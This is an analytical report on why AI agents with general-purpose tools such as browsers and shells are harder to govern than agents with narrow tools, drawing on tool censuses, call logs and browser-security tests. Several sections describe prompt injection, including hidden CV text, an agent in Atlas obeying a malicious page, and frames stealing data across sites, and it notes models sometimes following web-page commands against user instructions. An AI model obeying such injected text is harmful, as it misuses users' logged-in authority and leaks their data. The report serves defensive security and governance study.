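# General-purpose AI agent tools on the open web and local files: why they are harder to control

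## Narrow tools and general tools

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model, such as a calendar, a database or a bank account. On its own, a language model only produces text, so it can draft a letter to a supplier but needs another program to send it.

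A payment tool can only send payments, while a web browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or control of the mouse and keyboard lets an agent do almost anything a person could do at the same machine. Stein (2026) distinguishes such narrow-purpose tools from general-purpose ones in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, and argues that narrow ones are easier to govern. A tool for transferring cryptocurrency has clear uses and risks, but a browser can download either a file the task needs or malware.

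The argument is plausible but imprecise, because "easier to govern" could mean several things. Looking first at what happens when an agent uses a tool helps distinguish them.

### What happens in a tool call

A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that specifies its arguments. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and a value for each argument. Ordinary software, not the model, then carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract between the application and the model. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model requests a tool named get_weather with the arguments "San Francisco, CA" and "celsius",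 and the software returns the text "15 degrees".

Tool results can also be images. An agent that operates a desktop requests a screenshot, then a click, then another screenshot to see what the click did. The cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool or the software reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

A developer can limit an agent by programming the software between the model and its tools to refuse some requests, since every request passes through it before anything happens. The software can also hold passwords that the model never receives, because the model gets only the schema and the results. These controls depend on the developer's own software running the tool. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the work is usually complete by the time the developer's application receives a record of it.

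A narrow tool typically wraps an API, a defined interface through which one program can call another's listed operations with specified arguments. Developers often publish tools as an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard introduced in November 2024. An agent's action space is the set of actions that its tools make possible.

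An agent's action space can be wider than its list of tools shows. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if the user supplies a login, or through code execution if the user supplies access tokens. Removing the Drive tool therefore does little to restrict access to the files if the agent still has a browser and the login.

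### Two ways of sorting tools

The most widely borrowed vocabulary for agent tools comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI and NIST held a workshop with about 140 experts in January 2025, and NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, presents two taxonomies from the workshop.

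One way to classify tools is by purpose. Perception tools, such as internal databases, monitoring systems and internet search, let a model read its environment. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, simulations and memory, help it plan or analyse. Action tools change the environment, and there are many of them, including logins, digital wallets, code execution, calendar access, phone calls and robotic arms.

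The other taxonomy crosses what a tool may change with whether its environment is a trusted one:

| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Answering questions from a fixed store of documents | Using one application through its screen or its API | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted environment | Deep research on the web | Browser use | Computer use |

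Stein keeps the division into perception, reasoning and action but adapts the rest into a single distinction between narrow-purpose tools, which work in constrained environments, and general-purpose tools, which work in unconstrained ones. (The term "constrained environment" is Stein's; NIST refers to trusted environments and constrained permissions.) In Stein's table, searching for tickets through a Ticketmaster tool is narrow perception, and sending cryptocurrency through a Coinbase tool is narrow action. Searching the internet through DuckDuckGo is general perception. The table's example of general action is Desktop Commander, an MCP server, and it describes the agent as using a computer via mouse clicks. Stein rates general action tools as enlarging an agent's action space the most.

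The simplification is useful, but it obscures the difference between what an agent can do and whose text it reads. These are separate questions, even if a browser broadens both at once. Stein counts running arbitrary code as general-purpose, while NIST places a coding agent in a trusted repository on the safer row of its grid because nobody hostile wrote the files it reads.

### Paying a 90-pound invoice

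Suppose a supplier sends a firm (the operator) an invoice for 90 pounds, and the firm wants its agent to pay it.

One option is a tool with the form pay(payee, amount). The operator can then write a rule that allows a call only if the payee is on an approved list and the amount is above zero and at most 100 pounds. Every call to this tool consists of a payee and an amount, so the rule covers every possible call, including those the operator never thought about. It takes a few lines of ordinary code, and it applies regardless of why the model made the request, even if the model was confused or deceived.

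A complete rule can still allow payments that should not be made. An agent stuck in a loop could pay the same 90 pounds twenty times, and each payment would pass. The operator would need to add a daily limit, which is easy because every call includes the amount and the software can add them up. A duplicate invoice from an approved supplier would also pass. But the operator can work out in advance the most money the agent could pay and who could receive it.

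The other option is to give the agent a browser, or a whole desktop, and let it use the bank's website. The agent opens the site, logs in, clicks the button for a new payment, types the supplier's name, types 90, and clicks to confirm. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a click request contains a pair of screen coordinates, and a typing request contains a string of characters. The characters go to whatever part of the screen the last click selected, so "90" is an amount if the cursor is in the amount box and a payment reference if it is one box lower. Similarly, a click at (640, 410) might send the money, but the same click a minute earlier might have closed an advert.

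Tools built for browsers have the same property. *Keyboard & Mouse*, in the documentation for the popular browser-automation program Playwright, describes a clicking tool that needs only x and y coordinates. Some browser tools take a page element instead of a position, but Anthropic's *Browser use tool* identifies the element by a label such as "ref_2", which nobody can interpret without the page.

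The payment tool and the click tool each take two arguments and have a schema, and software can inspect every call to either. But the payment tool's interface fixes in advance what a payee and an amount mean, whereas the meaning of a click's coordinates depends on what the screen shows at that moment, which the website's owner decides. The operator can't write "at most 100 pounds" as a rule about clicks, because no click contains a sum of money.

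To get around this, the operator's software could read the page before each click, find the payment form and extract the payee and the amount. That would work for one bank until the bank redesigned its site, and it amounts to rebuilding pay(payee, amount) in a harder way. Alternatively, the operator could rely on a limit set at the bank. The bank's computers receive a payee and an amount however the request arose, so a 100-pound limit on the account will stop a larger payment no matter what the agent clicks. This works well when the other party offers the right limit, but many sites a browser can reach have no reason to offer one.

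### Four points of control

As the invoice example shows, an operator can control four things about an agent: which actions it can take, whose content reaches it, whose authority it acts with, and who can review its actions in time.

The payment tool allows one action, and the operator can list its permitted forms. With a browser, the agent can do whatever the bank's site or any other site allows, so a list of permitted actions would have to cover websites the operator has never seen. Restricting which sites the browser can open is still worth doing, but it doesn't limit what the agent does on a permitted site.

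The content an agent reads matters because of prompt injection, in which someone places text in that content so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C traces the problem to how language models work. A database engine can keep commands and data strictly apart, but a language model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no enforced boundary between its operator's request and a stranger's text. David C gives the example of a recruiting system that scores CVs, where a candidate with no access to the system gets a CV approved by hiding text in it. This kind of attack, in which the attacker only writes something that the system later processes, is called indirect prompt injection.

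The payment tool returns a short confirmation written by the payment service. A browser returns whole pages, including adverts, comments and messages, any of which might come from an attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands found in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. The company trains its models to resist such commands and runs classifiers (programs that flag suspicious input) over the screenshots, but it still advises developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data and actions. A narrow payment tool protects against this risk less than people usually assume, because the agent still has to learn about the invoice somehow. If it reads the supplier's email, the supplier's text reaches the model.

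The operator's software can hold a credential that only lets it start payments, but an agent in a browser works inside a logged-in session, where the bank treats it as the customer. It can add payees, change the postal address and read ten years of statements, none of which is needed to pay the invoice. Developers can put the username and password in the prompt so that the agent can log in by itself, but Anthropic warns that working inside applications with a login raises the risk of a bad outcome from prompt injection.

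Judging from the example, I think the browser does worst on review, because a reviewer can't tell from the request what they are approving.

With the payment tool, a person sees a question such as "Pay this supplier 90 pounds?" and can answer it. With the browser, the person is asked whether to allow a click at (640, 410), and needs to see the screen and remember some of the previous steps to make sense of the question. Claude can also return several actions in one response, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, so it can finish a multistep action within a single turn. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action in the group. People soon tire of being asked about every click, but asking only about the important ones requires a way to identify them.

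Reviewing actions afterwards is a weaker substitute. A reviewer can read a log of calls to the payment tool like a ledger, but needs the matching screenshots to understand a log of clicks. A late review also helps only if someone can undo the action, which is one reason participants in the NIST workshop also proposed classifying tools by reversibility and ease of monitoring.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

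Computer security had rules for limiting authority long before there were AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out the rule of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The same page, reproduced in Levchenko's slides for a university security course, *Principles* (2017), lists two other relevant rules. Fail-safe defaults means denying access unless it is explicitly permitted. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. The payment rule satisfies all three fairly well, but software can check every click in the browser and still fail at complete mediation, because the check can't establish what the click gives access to.

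A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy (1988), *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare let its compiler write files in the compiler's home directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The user presumably had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing information.

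Hardy finds that the obvious repairs fail. The compiler can't refuse to write to other directories, because users have good reasons to write there. Checking for the billing file's name isn't enough, because the directory holds other sensitive files and will hold more. Hardy thinks the problem is that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and the company, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. He favours using a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file but would have none for the billing file.

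An agent that reads a supplier's invoice and pays from the operator's account is in the compiler's position. David C thinks the agent's position is worse, because engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but a language model is "inherently confusable", and so advises designers to focus on limits that don't depend on the model. David C also cites a rule of thumb that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the agent from paying any invoice it had read, since a supplier has no right to spend the operator's money. The payment tool allows a compromise in which the supplier's text may influence which call the model makes but can't change the list or the ceiling, which the operator sets.

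Riggs, Hamin and colleagues summarised the responses to a CAISI request for information on agent security and reported widespread agreement that the old principles remain relevant but need adapting.

### Breadth is a matter of degree, and it isn't autonomy

Many tools fall between the payment tool and the open browser. A tool that can pay only one supplier is narrower than pay(payee, amount), which is narrower than a bank's full API. A browser confined to the bank's site comes next, then an unrestricted browser, then the whole desktop. The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of how much it can do, because a shell can be a single tool whose only argument is a command that can run almost any program. Developers can also narrow a broad tool from outside with a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network addresses a process can reach.

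People find it hard to tell narrow tools from general ones. When Stein had six experts label 100 MCP servers each as narrow or general, they agreed with a language model's labels 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.3. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the division into perception, reasoning and action, 14 validators reached 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.7. It is apparently much easier to tell whether a tool reads or acts than how general it is, so any count of general-purpose tools calls for some caution.

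Autonomy, a different property, is how far an agent proceeds without direction from a person. Stein attributes it to how someone has configured the system, not to the tools. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission as it goes or complete many steps from one prompt, with the same tools in both cases. An agent that can use a browser but asks before every click has broad tools and very little autonomy. One that pays approved suppliers overnight, with no one watching, has a narrow tool and a lot of autonomy. The second agent may well be safer, because a tired reviewer learns little from a click.

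The two properties do interact. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. Under the operator's rule, ten calls to the payment tool can move at most 1,000 pounds, and only to approved suppliers. Ten steps in a browser might not complete one payment form, or they might be enough to change the account's password.

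## What 177,000 published tools show

Nobody keeps a register of the tools that agents use, and companies build many of them for internal use and never publish them. But developers have released thousands of MCP servers on public sites since November 2024, usually with a description of each tool, so a partial census is possible. Stein's study, which distinguishes narrow tools from general ones, is mainly such a census. It covers 177,436 tools published up to February 2026 and provides the most direct evidence on how many general-purpose tools can take actions as well as read information.

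General-purpose tools are a small minority of the tools developers publish, but they receive almost half of the downloads, and nearly all of those downloads are of servers that can take actions. These findings depend on choices about what to count and how to label it.

### How the census works

Stein searched GitHub, where most open-source developers share their code, for projects with the words "mcp server" in their name, description, documentation or tags. He added servers from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates, projects that no GitHub user had starred, and servers that didn't describe their tools clearly, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reject entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers, with about nine tools each.

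These filters remove a lot of abandoned and half-finished work but also limit the census to public, documented software that somebody noticed. Private tools don't appear, so Stein treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

The same model labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, based on its name, description and arguments. For generality, the model assigned one label per server, and Stein applied that label to every tool on the server because a server usually connects an agent to a single environment. A tool that only takes a screenshot therefore counts as general-purpose if it belongs to a browser server.

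The labelling instructions define open environments with the examples "computer use, browser automation, web scraping, generic file system access". Their examples of constrained environments include internal databases and the APIs of Stripe (a payment company), GitHub and Slack.

The label describes where a tool works and doesn't measure how much harm it could do. A web scraper counts as general-purpose even though it only reads pages. By contrast, one of the worked examples in the instructions classes a server for Base, a cryptocurrency network, as constrained because it offers a fixed set of operations on one network. Yet this server can send tokens and deploy smart contracts (programs that run on the network) without outside approval. An operator could cap its transfers, as with the payment tool, but that wouldn't change the label.

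Stein measured popularity by monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, the standard public sources of JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, about one in five, had matching data, and every result about downloads comes from this group. A download means an installation, such as a developer adding a browser server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine. It doesn't show whether the agent ever called the tools.

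### A seventh of the tools, almost half of the downloads

The following shares cover the whole period. The table sorts the same tools twice, once by generality and once by what they do.

| | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 14.3% | 45.4% |
| Narrow-purpose | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

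General-purpose tools have about three times the share of downloads that their numbers would suggest. This is less surprising given that a narrow server typically covers one service, so developers need thousands of them, whereas one browser server works on almost any website. General-purpose servers also tend to have fewer tools, roughly six per server against ten for narrow ones, so they make up about 21% of servers but only 14.3% of tools.

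Over the 16 months, the general-purpose share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%. The general-purpose share of published servers stayed at about 21%, so the increase came from what people chose to install. Stein reports on the institute's blog that total downloads grew from about 80,000 a month to 14 million. Monthly downloads of general-purpose servers therefore rose from tens of thousands to about seven million.

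The share of action tools rose much faster, from 27% to 65% of downloads. For tools from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Tools for particular applications drove the early growth, with code execution contributing a little, and browser and computer-control tools drove the later growth. Stein's examples are Microsoft's server for Playwright, tools that operate a mobile phone remotely, and tools that control a Mac through Apple's scripting language. Servers from registered companies contain under 5% of the tools in the census but received 45 million of its 78 million downloads.

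Stein also fitted a curve to the growth in the general-purpose share of downloads. The curve levels off at 55%, but the 95% confidence interval for that level runs from 50% to 100%. The share may therefore have almost stopped growing, or it may keep growing until nearly every download is general-purpose.

Some numbers differ between versions of the study. Stein's blog post gives the starting share of action tools as 24%, while the paper and the abstract on the institute's website give 27%. The share of general-purpose downloads that involve action is 95% in the blog post and 94% in the paper. Several other figures differ by a point or two, so the blog post may be based on an earlier version of the data. The starting share is probably the least stable number because downloads were so low in the first months, but the rise in the share of action tools is far larger than the gap between the two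 starting figures.

### What the 94% counts

According to Stein, 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved action capabilities, while 95% of downloaded perception tools worked in constrained environments. Stein infers that potentially consequential actions are increasingly happening in the least controlled environments.

The 94% appears to be the share of downloads that went to servers able to act. Stein labelled each tool separately, but gave each server the highest level of impact that any of its tools had, with action ranking highest. The study didn't measure how much of their time with general-purpose tools agents spend changing things.

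Suppose a browser server has nine tools that read pages and one that clicks. The whole server counts as an action server, so if 1,000 developers install it, all 1,000 installations count towards the 94%, including one by a developer whose agent only reads technical documentation. Where Stein reports shares of tools instead of servers, each installation counts as one use of every tool on the server, so the same 1,000 installations count as 9,000 uses of perception tools and 1,000 uses of an action tool. The two methods give opposite impressions of the same server, and neither measures actual tool calls.

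Labelling servers by their most powerful tool could make the 94% misleadingly high, but the effect seems modest based on the study's other figures. Perception tools received 31.7% of downloads, and general-purpose ones received only 5% of that, or 1.6 percentage points. Reasoning tools received 3.3 points in total. Even if every reasoning tool were general-purpose, tools that don't act would account for at most 4.9 of the 45.4 points that went to general-purpose tools, so at least 89% of general-purpose downloads would still have gone to action tools. This assumes that Stein weighted all of these shares in the same way, which isn't certain from the paper. If that assumption holds, the popular general-purpose servers consist mostly of action tools, and their label doesn't depend on a single tool.

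A high figure is also unsurprising, because a browser that can't click or type is of little use on most websites, and a shell that can run programs can almost always change files. The 94% is best read as showing that people rarely install general-purpose tools that only read. An operator who wants an agent to only read the open web could still install an ordinary browser server and have the surrounding software block its clicking and typing tools, but the installation would look the same in Stein's data.

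Even a count of actual calls wouldn't distinguish a click that opens the next page of search results from a click that sends a payment, because both use the same action tool. The finding that most perception tools work in constrained environments also doesn't mean that the text they return is safe to read, since strangers can write to many of the services behind an API.

### Where the numbers could mislead

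The labels for generality are the weakest part of the census. The experts and the model agreed 72% of the time, but a kappa of 0.3 implies that they would have agreed about 60% of the time by labelling at random in the same proportions. Chance agreement is high because most servers are narrow, so both labellers usually answer "narrow".

The labelling instructions include an example of a server with almost no documentation, described only as a collection of servers for AI agents, and label it as open. This encourages the model to label other poorly documented servers as open, which would inflate the general-purpose share. The effect is probably limited, because Stein dropped servers without clearly defined tools and because undocumented servers are unlikely to be popular.

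The download figures depend heavily on a few servers. The top 13 servers on each registry accounted for 79.3% of downloads on NPM and 42.9% on PyPI. Stein acknowledges that mislabelling a few popular servers could affect the results. But a person could check those 26 servers by hand in an afternoon, and a Playwright server is clearly a general-purpose tool. The low agreement among labellers therefore casts more doubt on the 14.3% figure for tools than on the 45.4% figure for downloads.

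Concentration causes another problem, which checking labels wouldn't solve. A company that sets up a new virtual machine for each task could install the same server thousands of times, while a developer who installs a server once and uses it daily for a year adds only one install to the count.

Many uses don't produce a download. If someone connects a chatbot to their calendar through a connector that the chatbot's provider has already installed, NPM and PyPI record nothing. They also don't count remote servers, cached copies or private mirrors. Connectors usually link to a single service, so leaving them out probably makes general-purpose tools look more popular than they are. Stein compared the downloads with use counts from Smithery, which include some remote servers, and found that the downloads lean modestly towards developers. Tools for IT work made up about 90% of downloads and 80%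 of Smithery uses. Stein cautions that the downloads may mostly show which tools developers are trying out rather than which they rely on in routine work.

A census of separately published MCP servers also has a large omission in the other direction, because it leaves out the shell and file tools typically built into coding agents. These are among the broadest tools that agents have, and users don't need to install an MCP server to get them.

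The rise over time is measured imperfectly because Stein collected each server's description only once, in October 2025 for the older servers and February 2026 for the newer ones. If a server could only read when it came out in early 2025 and gained the ability to write that summer, it counts as an action server from the start. Such cases would make the shift towards action look smaller than it was. Additions to the older servers after October are missing from the data.

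### From published tools to tool calls

Larger censuses have appeared since, but their totals depend heavily on counting rules. The largest, *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) by researchers at the AI company Cohere, combined seven public directories in May 2026 and counted 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers. That is nearly four times Stein's count from three months earlier, though much of the difference probably comes from Stein's stricter filters. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026), with a dataset from June 2026, lists far fewer tools than Cohere, with 284,845 tool records and 78,302 candidate servers, which can include false positives.

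Cohere says its count measures the supply of tools, not their adoption. A published tool shows that a developer thought an operation was concrete enough to automate, but it may show nothing more. Cohere also found that only 2.6% of the tools could carry out a whole occupational task, as defined in a US government database of jobs. Many of the others handled part of a task, so an agent or a person would have to combine several of them to complete it. The number of tools available for an occupation is therefore a poor guide to how much of its work agents are doing.

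Configuration files offer slightly better evidence, because they record the servers a project has set up for its agents. Tounoussi and colleagues gathered 9,200 server entries from configuration files in public code and matched 5,975 to known servers. But they warn that these entries don't measure use either, since an agent may never call a server listed in its configuration.

Direct records of tool calls exist mainly for coding agents. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 28.5 million calls made between May 2025 and September 2026 by GitHub's cloud agent, which works on a software project and submits its changes for review. File operations, including viewing, editing and searching, made up 39.9% of the calls, and shell use made up 37.4%. Operations on GitHub itself, such as posting comments and reading issues, made up 3.8%. Browser use, together with planning,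 memory and delegation to other agents, made up only about 2.6%.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 2 million calls by several coding agents, mostly Claude Code. More than 45% of the calls were shell commands. The data come from open-source developers who chose to have their sessions recorded, and these early adopters may not be typical.

About 77% of the calls by GitHub's agent used general-purpose tools, if general file access and shells count as general-purpose, as they do in Stein's labelling. General-purpose tools made up only 45.4% of MCP downloads, which suggests that the census understates how much coding agents depend on them. Browser servers helped drive the growth in downloads, but GitHub's agent rarely used a browser. The two datasets cover different users, so they don't contradict each other, but data on what people install can't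 establish what agents do.

The call records also show that a general-purpose tool's type reveals little about how it was used. Richards and colleagues put viewing a file and editing it in the same category. A shell command can list a folder's contents or delete the folder, and Baumann and colleagues found that most shell calls were operations on files or on Git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), an analysis of agents' computing demands, also concludes that understanding shell use requires looking at the commands and not just counting the calls. GitHub's agent starts each session in a fresh sandbox, so its shell is more constrained than Stein's label implies.

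Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best evidence on consequences. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents made through its API and had Claude assess each one from the surrounding conversation. In 80% of the calls, the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending a customer an email.

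These figures are more reassuring than Stein's. If most downloads are of tools that can act, but fewer than one call in a hundred does something irreversible, then the ability to act may rarely lead to serious trouble. But there are several reasons to discount this inference.

Human involvement is probably lower than 73%. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes saw a person where there was none. For instance, it can mistake a message from a user whom an agent is moderating for an instruction from someone supervising the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Involvement falls as tasks become harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, partly because approving every step is impractical when there are many.

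The 0.8% is a share of calls, and an agent makes many calls to complete a task. An agent paying an invoice through a browser can make a dozen harmless clicks and screenshots before the click that sends the money. Richards and colleagues collected sessions that averaged 45.6 calls. If 0.8% of the calls in such sessions were irreversible, there would be about one irreversible action for every three sessions. A tiny share of calls can therefore amount to a substantial share of tasks, though this isn't an estimate for GitHub's agent, which works in a sandbox and submits its changes for review. Anthropic can't do this calculation for its own customers because it has no reliable way to link their requests into sessions.

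Anthropic also can't tell whether a call took place in real use or in a test, or whether someone reviewed the result afterwards. Most importantly for comparing narrow and general tools, it didn't label the calls or publish its results by the generality of the tool. Stein has these labels but no data on calls. Nobody has yet published how often agents take irreversible actions through general-purpose tools compared with narrow ones, a figure that would settle the matter.

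### Governing agents by the type of tool

Stein's case for worrying about general-purpose tools depends less on the exact percentages than on how much people can infer from a tool's type. A company can decide whether its agents should have a tool for transferring cryptocurrency, and a regulator can ask which firms use one, but they learn almost nothing about what an agent will do from knowing that it has a browser.

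The difference between narrow and general-purpose tools already affects how people set permissions. As Stein describes it, Claude Code's settings let a user allow or block particular narrow tools, while potentially risky general-purpose operations, such as fetching data from a website, go to the user for review. As general-purpose tools spread, users have to review more calls.

Anthropic's data on Claude Code show how users respond to this burden. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, but by their 750th session they do so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily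 making anyone safer.

That may be right for programming, where, as Anthropic points out, people can test and compare an agent's work before releasing it. It is less convincing for payments or messages, where stepping in a minute later may achieve nothing. Stein suggests that permissions could instead depend on the context of a call, and that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate consequential actions such as large transfers and legal registrations. A bank can enforce such a rule however the request is made, but the agent's own software must first recognise that an action is a large transfer, which is difficult when the agent acts through clicks.

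Public monitoring faces the same difficulty. The study is part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, and Stein uses payments to show what a regulator could learn from published tools. The number of MCP servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein graded these servers by how much they could do without outside help, from viewing invoices to executing payments directly, and found a trend towards direct payment in cryptocurrency. A financial regulator could use these findings as an early warning and then ask particular firms for details.

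The warning works only because a payment server is recognisable as one. If a firm's agent pays suppliers through a public tool such as pay(payee, amount), that tool adds to the count of payment servers. If the agent pays through the bank's website, it adds at most one more download of a browser server, which looks the same as a download for testing web pages. The study's measure of stakes also misses this payment, because it matches each tool to an occupational task by the tool's description, and a browser server's description doesn't mention the bank. Stein accepts that the method can't meaningfully classify what agents do with general-purpose tools, and that it will reveal less about particular sectors if the trend towards such tools continues.

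Agents that write their own tools would weaken the method further. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of the servers created in January 2025 and 62% of those created in February 2026. These servers are still published, so anyone can count them, but an agent with shell access can also write a small program for one task and delete it afterwards.

As a partial remedy, Stein proposes monitoring skills, which are written workflows that tell an agent how to combine its tools for a given kind of work. Developers publish many of them in online registries. A skill for paying invoices through a bank's website would show what the agent is meant to do, which can't be seen from a browser download. However, a user can ask an agent with a browser to pay an invoice without publishing anything.

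## A browser agent on the open web

The web browser is a general-purpose tool that most people already use, and several companies have built agents into it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are browsers designed around an agent. Google has put its Gemini model into Chrome, and Anthropic offers Claude for Chrome, an extension (a small program that adds features to a browser). The agent works inside the user's logged-in sessions, so each website treats it as the user. Someone planning a holiday can ask an agent to research routes and restaurants in several tabs, make the reservations and add them to a calendar.

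Much of the research concerns Atlas, a browser OpenAI has since withdrawn. Reuters' *OpenAI launches AI browser Atlas* (2025) dates the launch to October 21, 2025. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026, and its later help page, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, gives instructions for former users. Some press accounts are less reliable on the dates. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* appeared while Atlas still worked, and the trade publication SC Media said Atlas lasted 20 months, though it lasted less than ten.

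OpenAI discontinued the browser but kept the agent, and now directs users to its ChatGPT desktop app and an extension for Chrome. According to BGR, OpenAI's James Sun explained that persuading people to change browsers had been much harder than adding features to the ones they already used.

### How browsers keep websites apart

Browsers have separated websites from one another since 1995, when the same-origin policy first appeared, according to the University of Washington. The policy stops a page from reading or changing content from a different origin. An origin is roughly a website's address, made up of the protocol (such as https), the domain name and a port number that users rarely see.

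Suppose the firm's bookkeeper logs into the bank in one tab. The bank's server gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that identifies the session. The browser attaches it to later requests to the bank, so the bookkeeper doesn't have to enter the password on every page. The bookkeeper then opens a malicious website in a second tab, and that page runs its own code in the browser. If the code tries to read the bank's page or its cookie, the browser blocks it because the two pages have different origins.

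The browser makes the same comparison when one page embeds another in a frame, as many sites do with adverts. The advert and the page around it appear in the same window, but neither can read the other unless both sites explicitly allow it.

The policy restricts sending requests less than it restricts reading responses. A malicious page can sometimes make the browser send a request to another site, with the user's cookie attached, and so trigger an action in the user's name. This attack is called cross-site request forgery. Many sites defend against it by putting a secret random value in each of their forms and rejecting any submission that lacks it. This works because the malicious page can't read the bank's form to get the value.

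Like the 100-pound rule on the payment tool, the same-origin policy covers cases nobody foresaw. The browser only compares addresses, so it doesn't have to judge whether a site is malicious. That is largely why people can now open almost any website without much risk to their other accounts.

### How an agent carries data across

The policy never applied to the user. The bookkeeper can read an account number in the bank's tab and type it into any other page, and the browser treats this as intentional.

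An agent takes over the bookkeeper's role in this arrangement. It reads the bank's tab, then types into a form on another site. The browser allows each step because the agent works for the user. Between the two steps, the account number is in the model's context, the text that the model is working from. The browser doesn't track what happens there, and nothing checks the two steps in combination.

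An agent also gets past the usual defence against forged requests. If it fills in the genuine form on the bank's transfer page, it submits the form's secret value along with everything else, and the bank has no reason to suspect that the instruction came from another website.

This can happen even if neither website has a flaw. The agent only has to read a malicious page and follow instructions in its text, which is called prompt injection. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) concludes that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. A browser agent has authority from every site where the user is logged in, while Hardy's compiler, a confused deputy, had authority from two sources.

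### Seven browsers and one demonstrated theft

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, both at the University of Washington, tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. They built test websites on separate domains, opened them in each browser, and asked the agent to summarise pages, answer questions and fill in text boxes. The table gives three of their results, with Atlas in its agent mode.

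| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
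| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four products can read a frame from another site and type into a page. If a prompt injection succeeds, those two abilities are enough for one site to steal data from another. Copilot read tabs from other sites freely, but it couldn't enter text anywhere, so it had no obvious way to pass on what it had read.

The researchers carried out the theft on Atlas in both directions. In one version, the outer page took content from a frame embedded in it. In the other, the embedded frame took content from the page around it, as if an advert on an email site could take the user's emails. The second version is more worrying because sites with private information often refuse to load in other sites' frames, and browsers often withhold the cookies that would log the user in there, which limits what the first version can steal.

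Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested prompt injection by asking each agent to do whatever the page instructed. Atlas complied, while Gemini, Claude and Comet refused. They found the conditions for the attack in those three agents but didn't try hard to find an injection that worked, and they warn that a more sophisticated attempt might still succeed.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their findings to every vendor more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful responses, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't reply. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared, but according to the university's later account, it also declined the report.

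OpenAI's objection has some merit because, in the test of whether agents obey web pages, the user told the agent to follow the page. A real victim would ask for something innocent, and an agent might then resist a page it had obeyed in the test. But the objection is about how easily an attack could begin. Once the agent in Atlas was acting on the malicious page's behalf, nothing else in the browser stopped the data from crossing between sites, and a better-trained model wouldn't change that.

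According to the university's account, browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Firefox was the least risky and also the most limited. Its agent gets information about a page only when the user clicks a button to summarise it. The browser then writes a prompt and shows it to the user. The prompt contains the text of the outer page but leaves out any frames, so the agent can't leak their contents.

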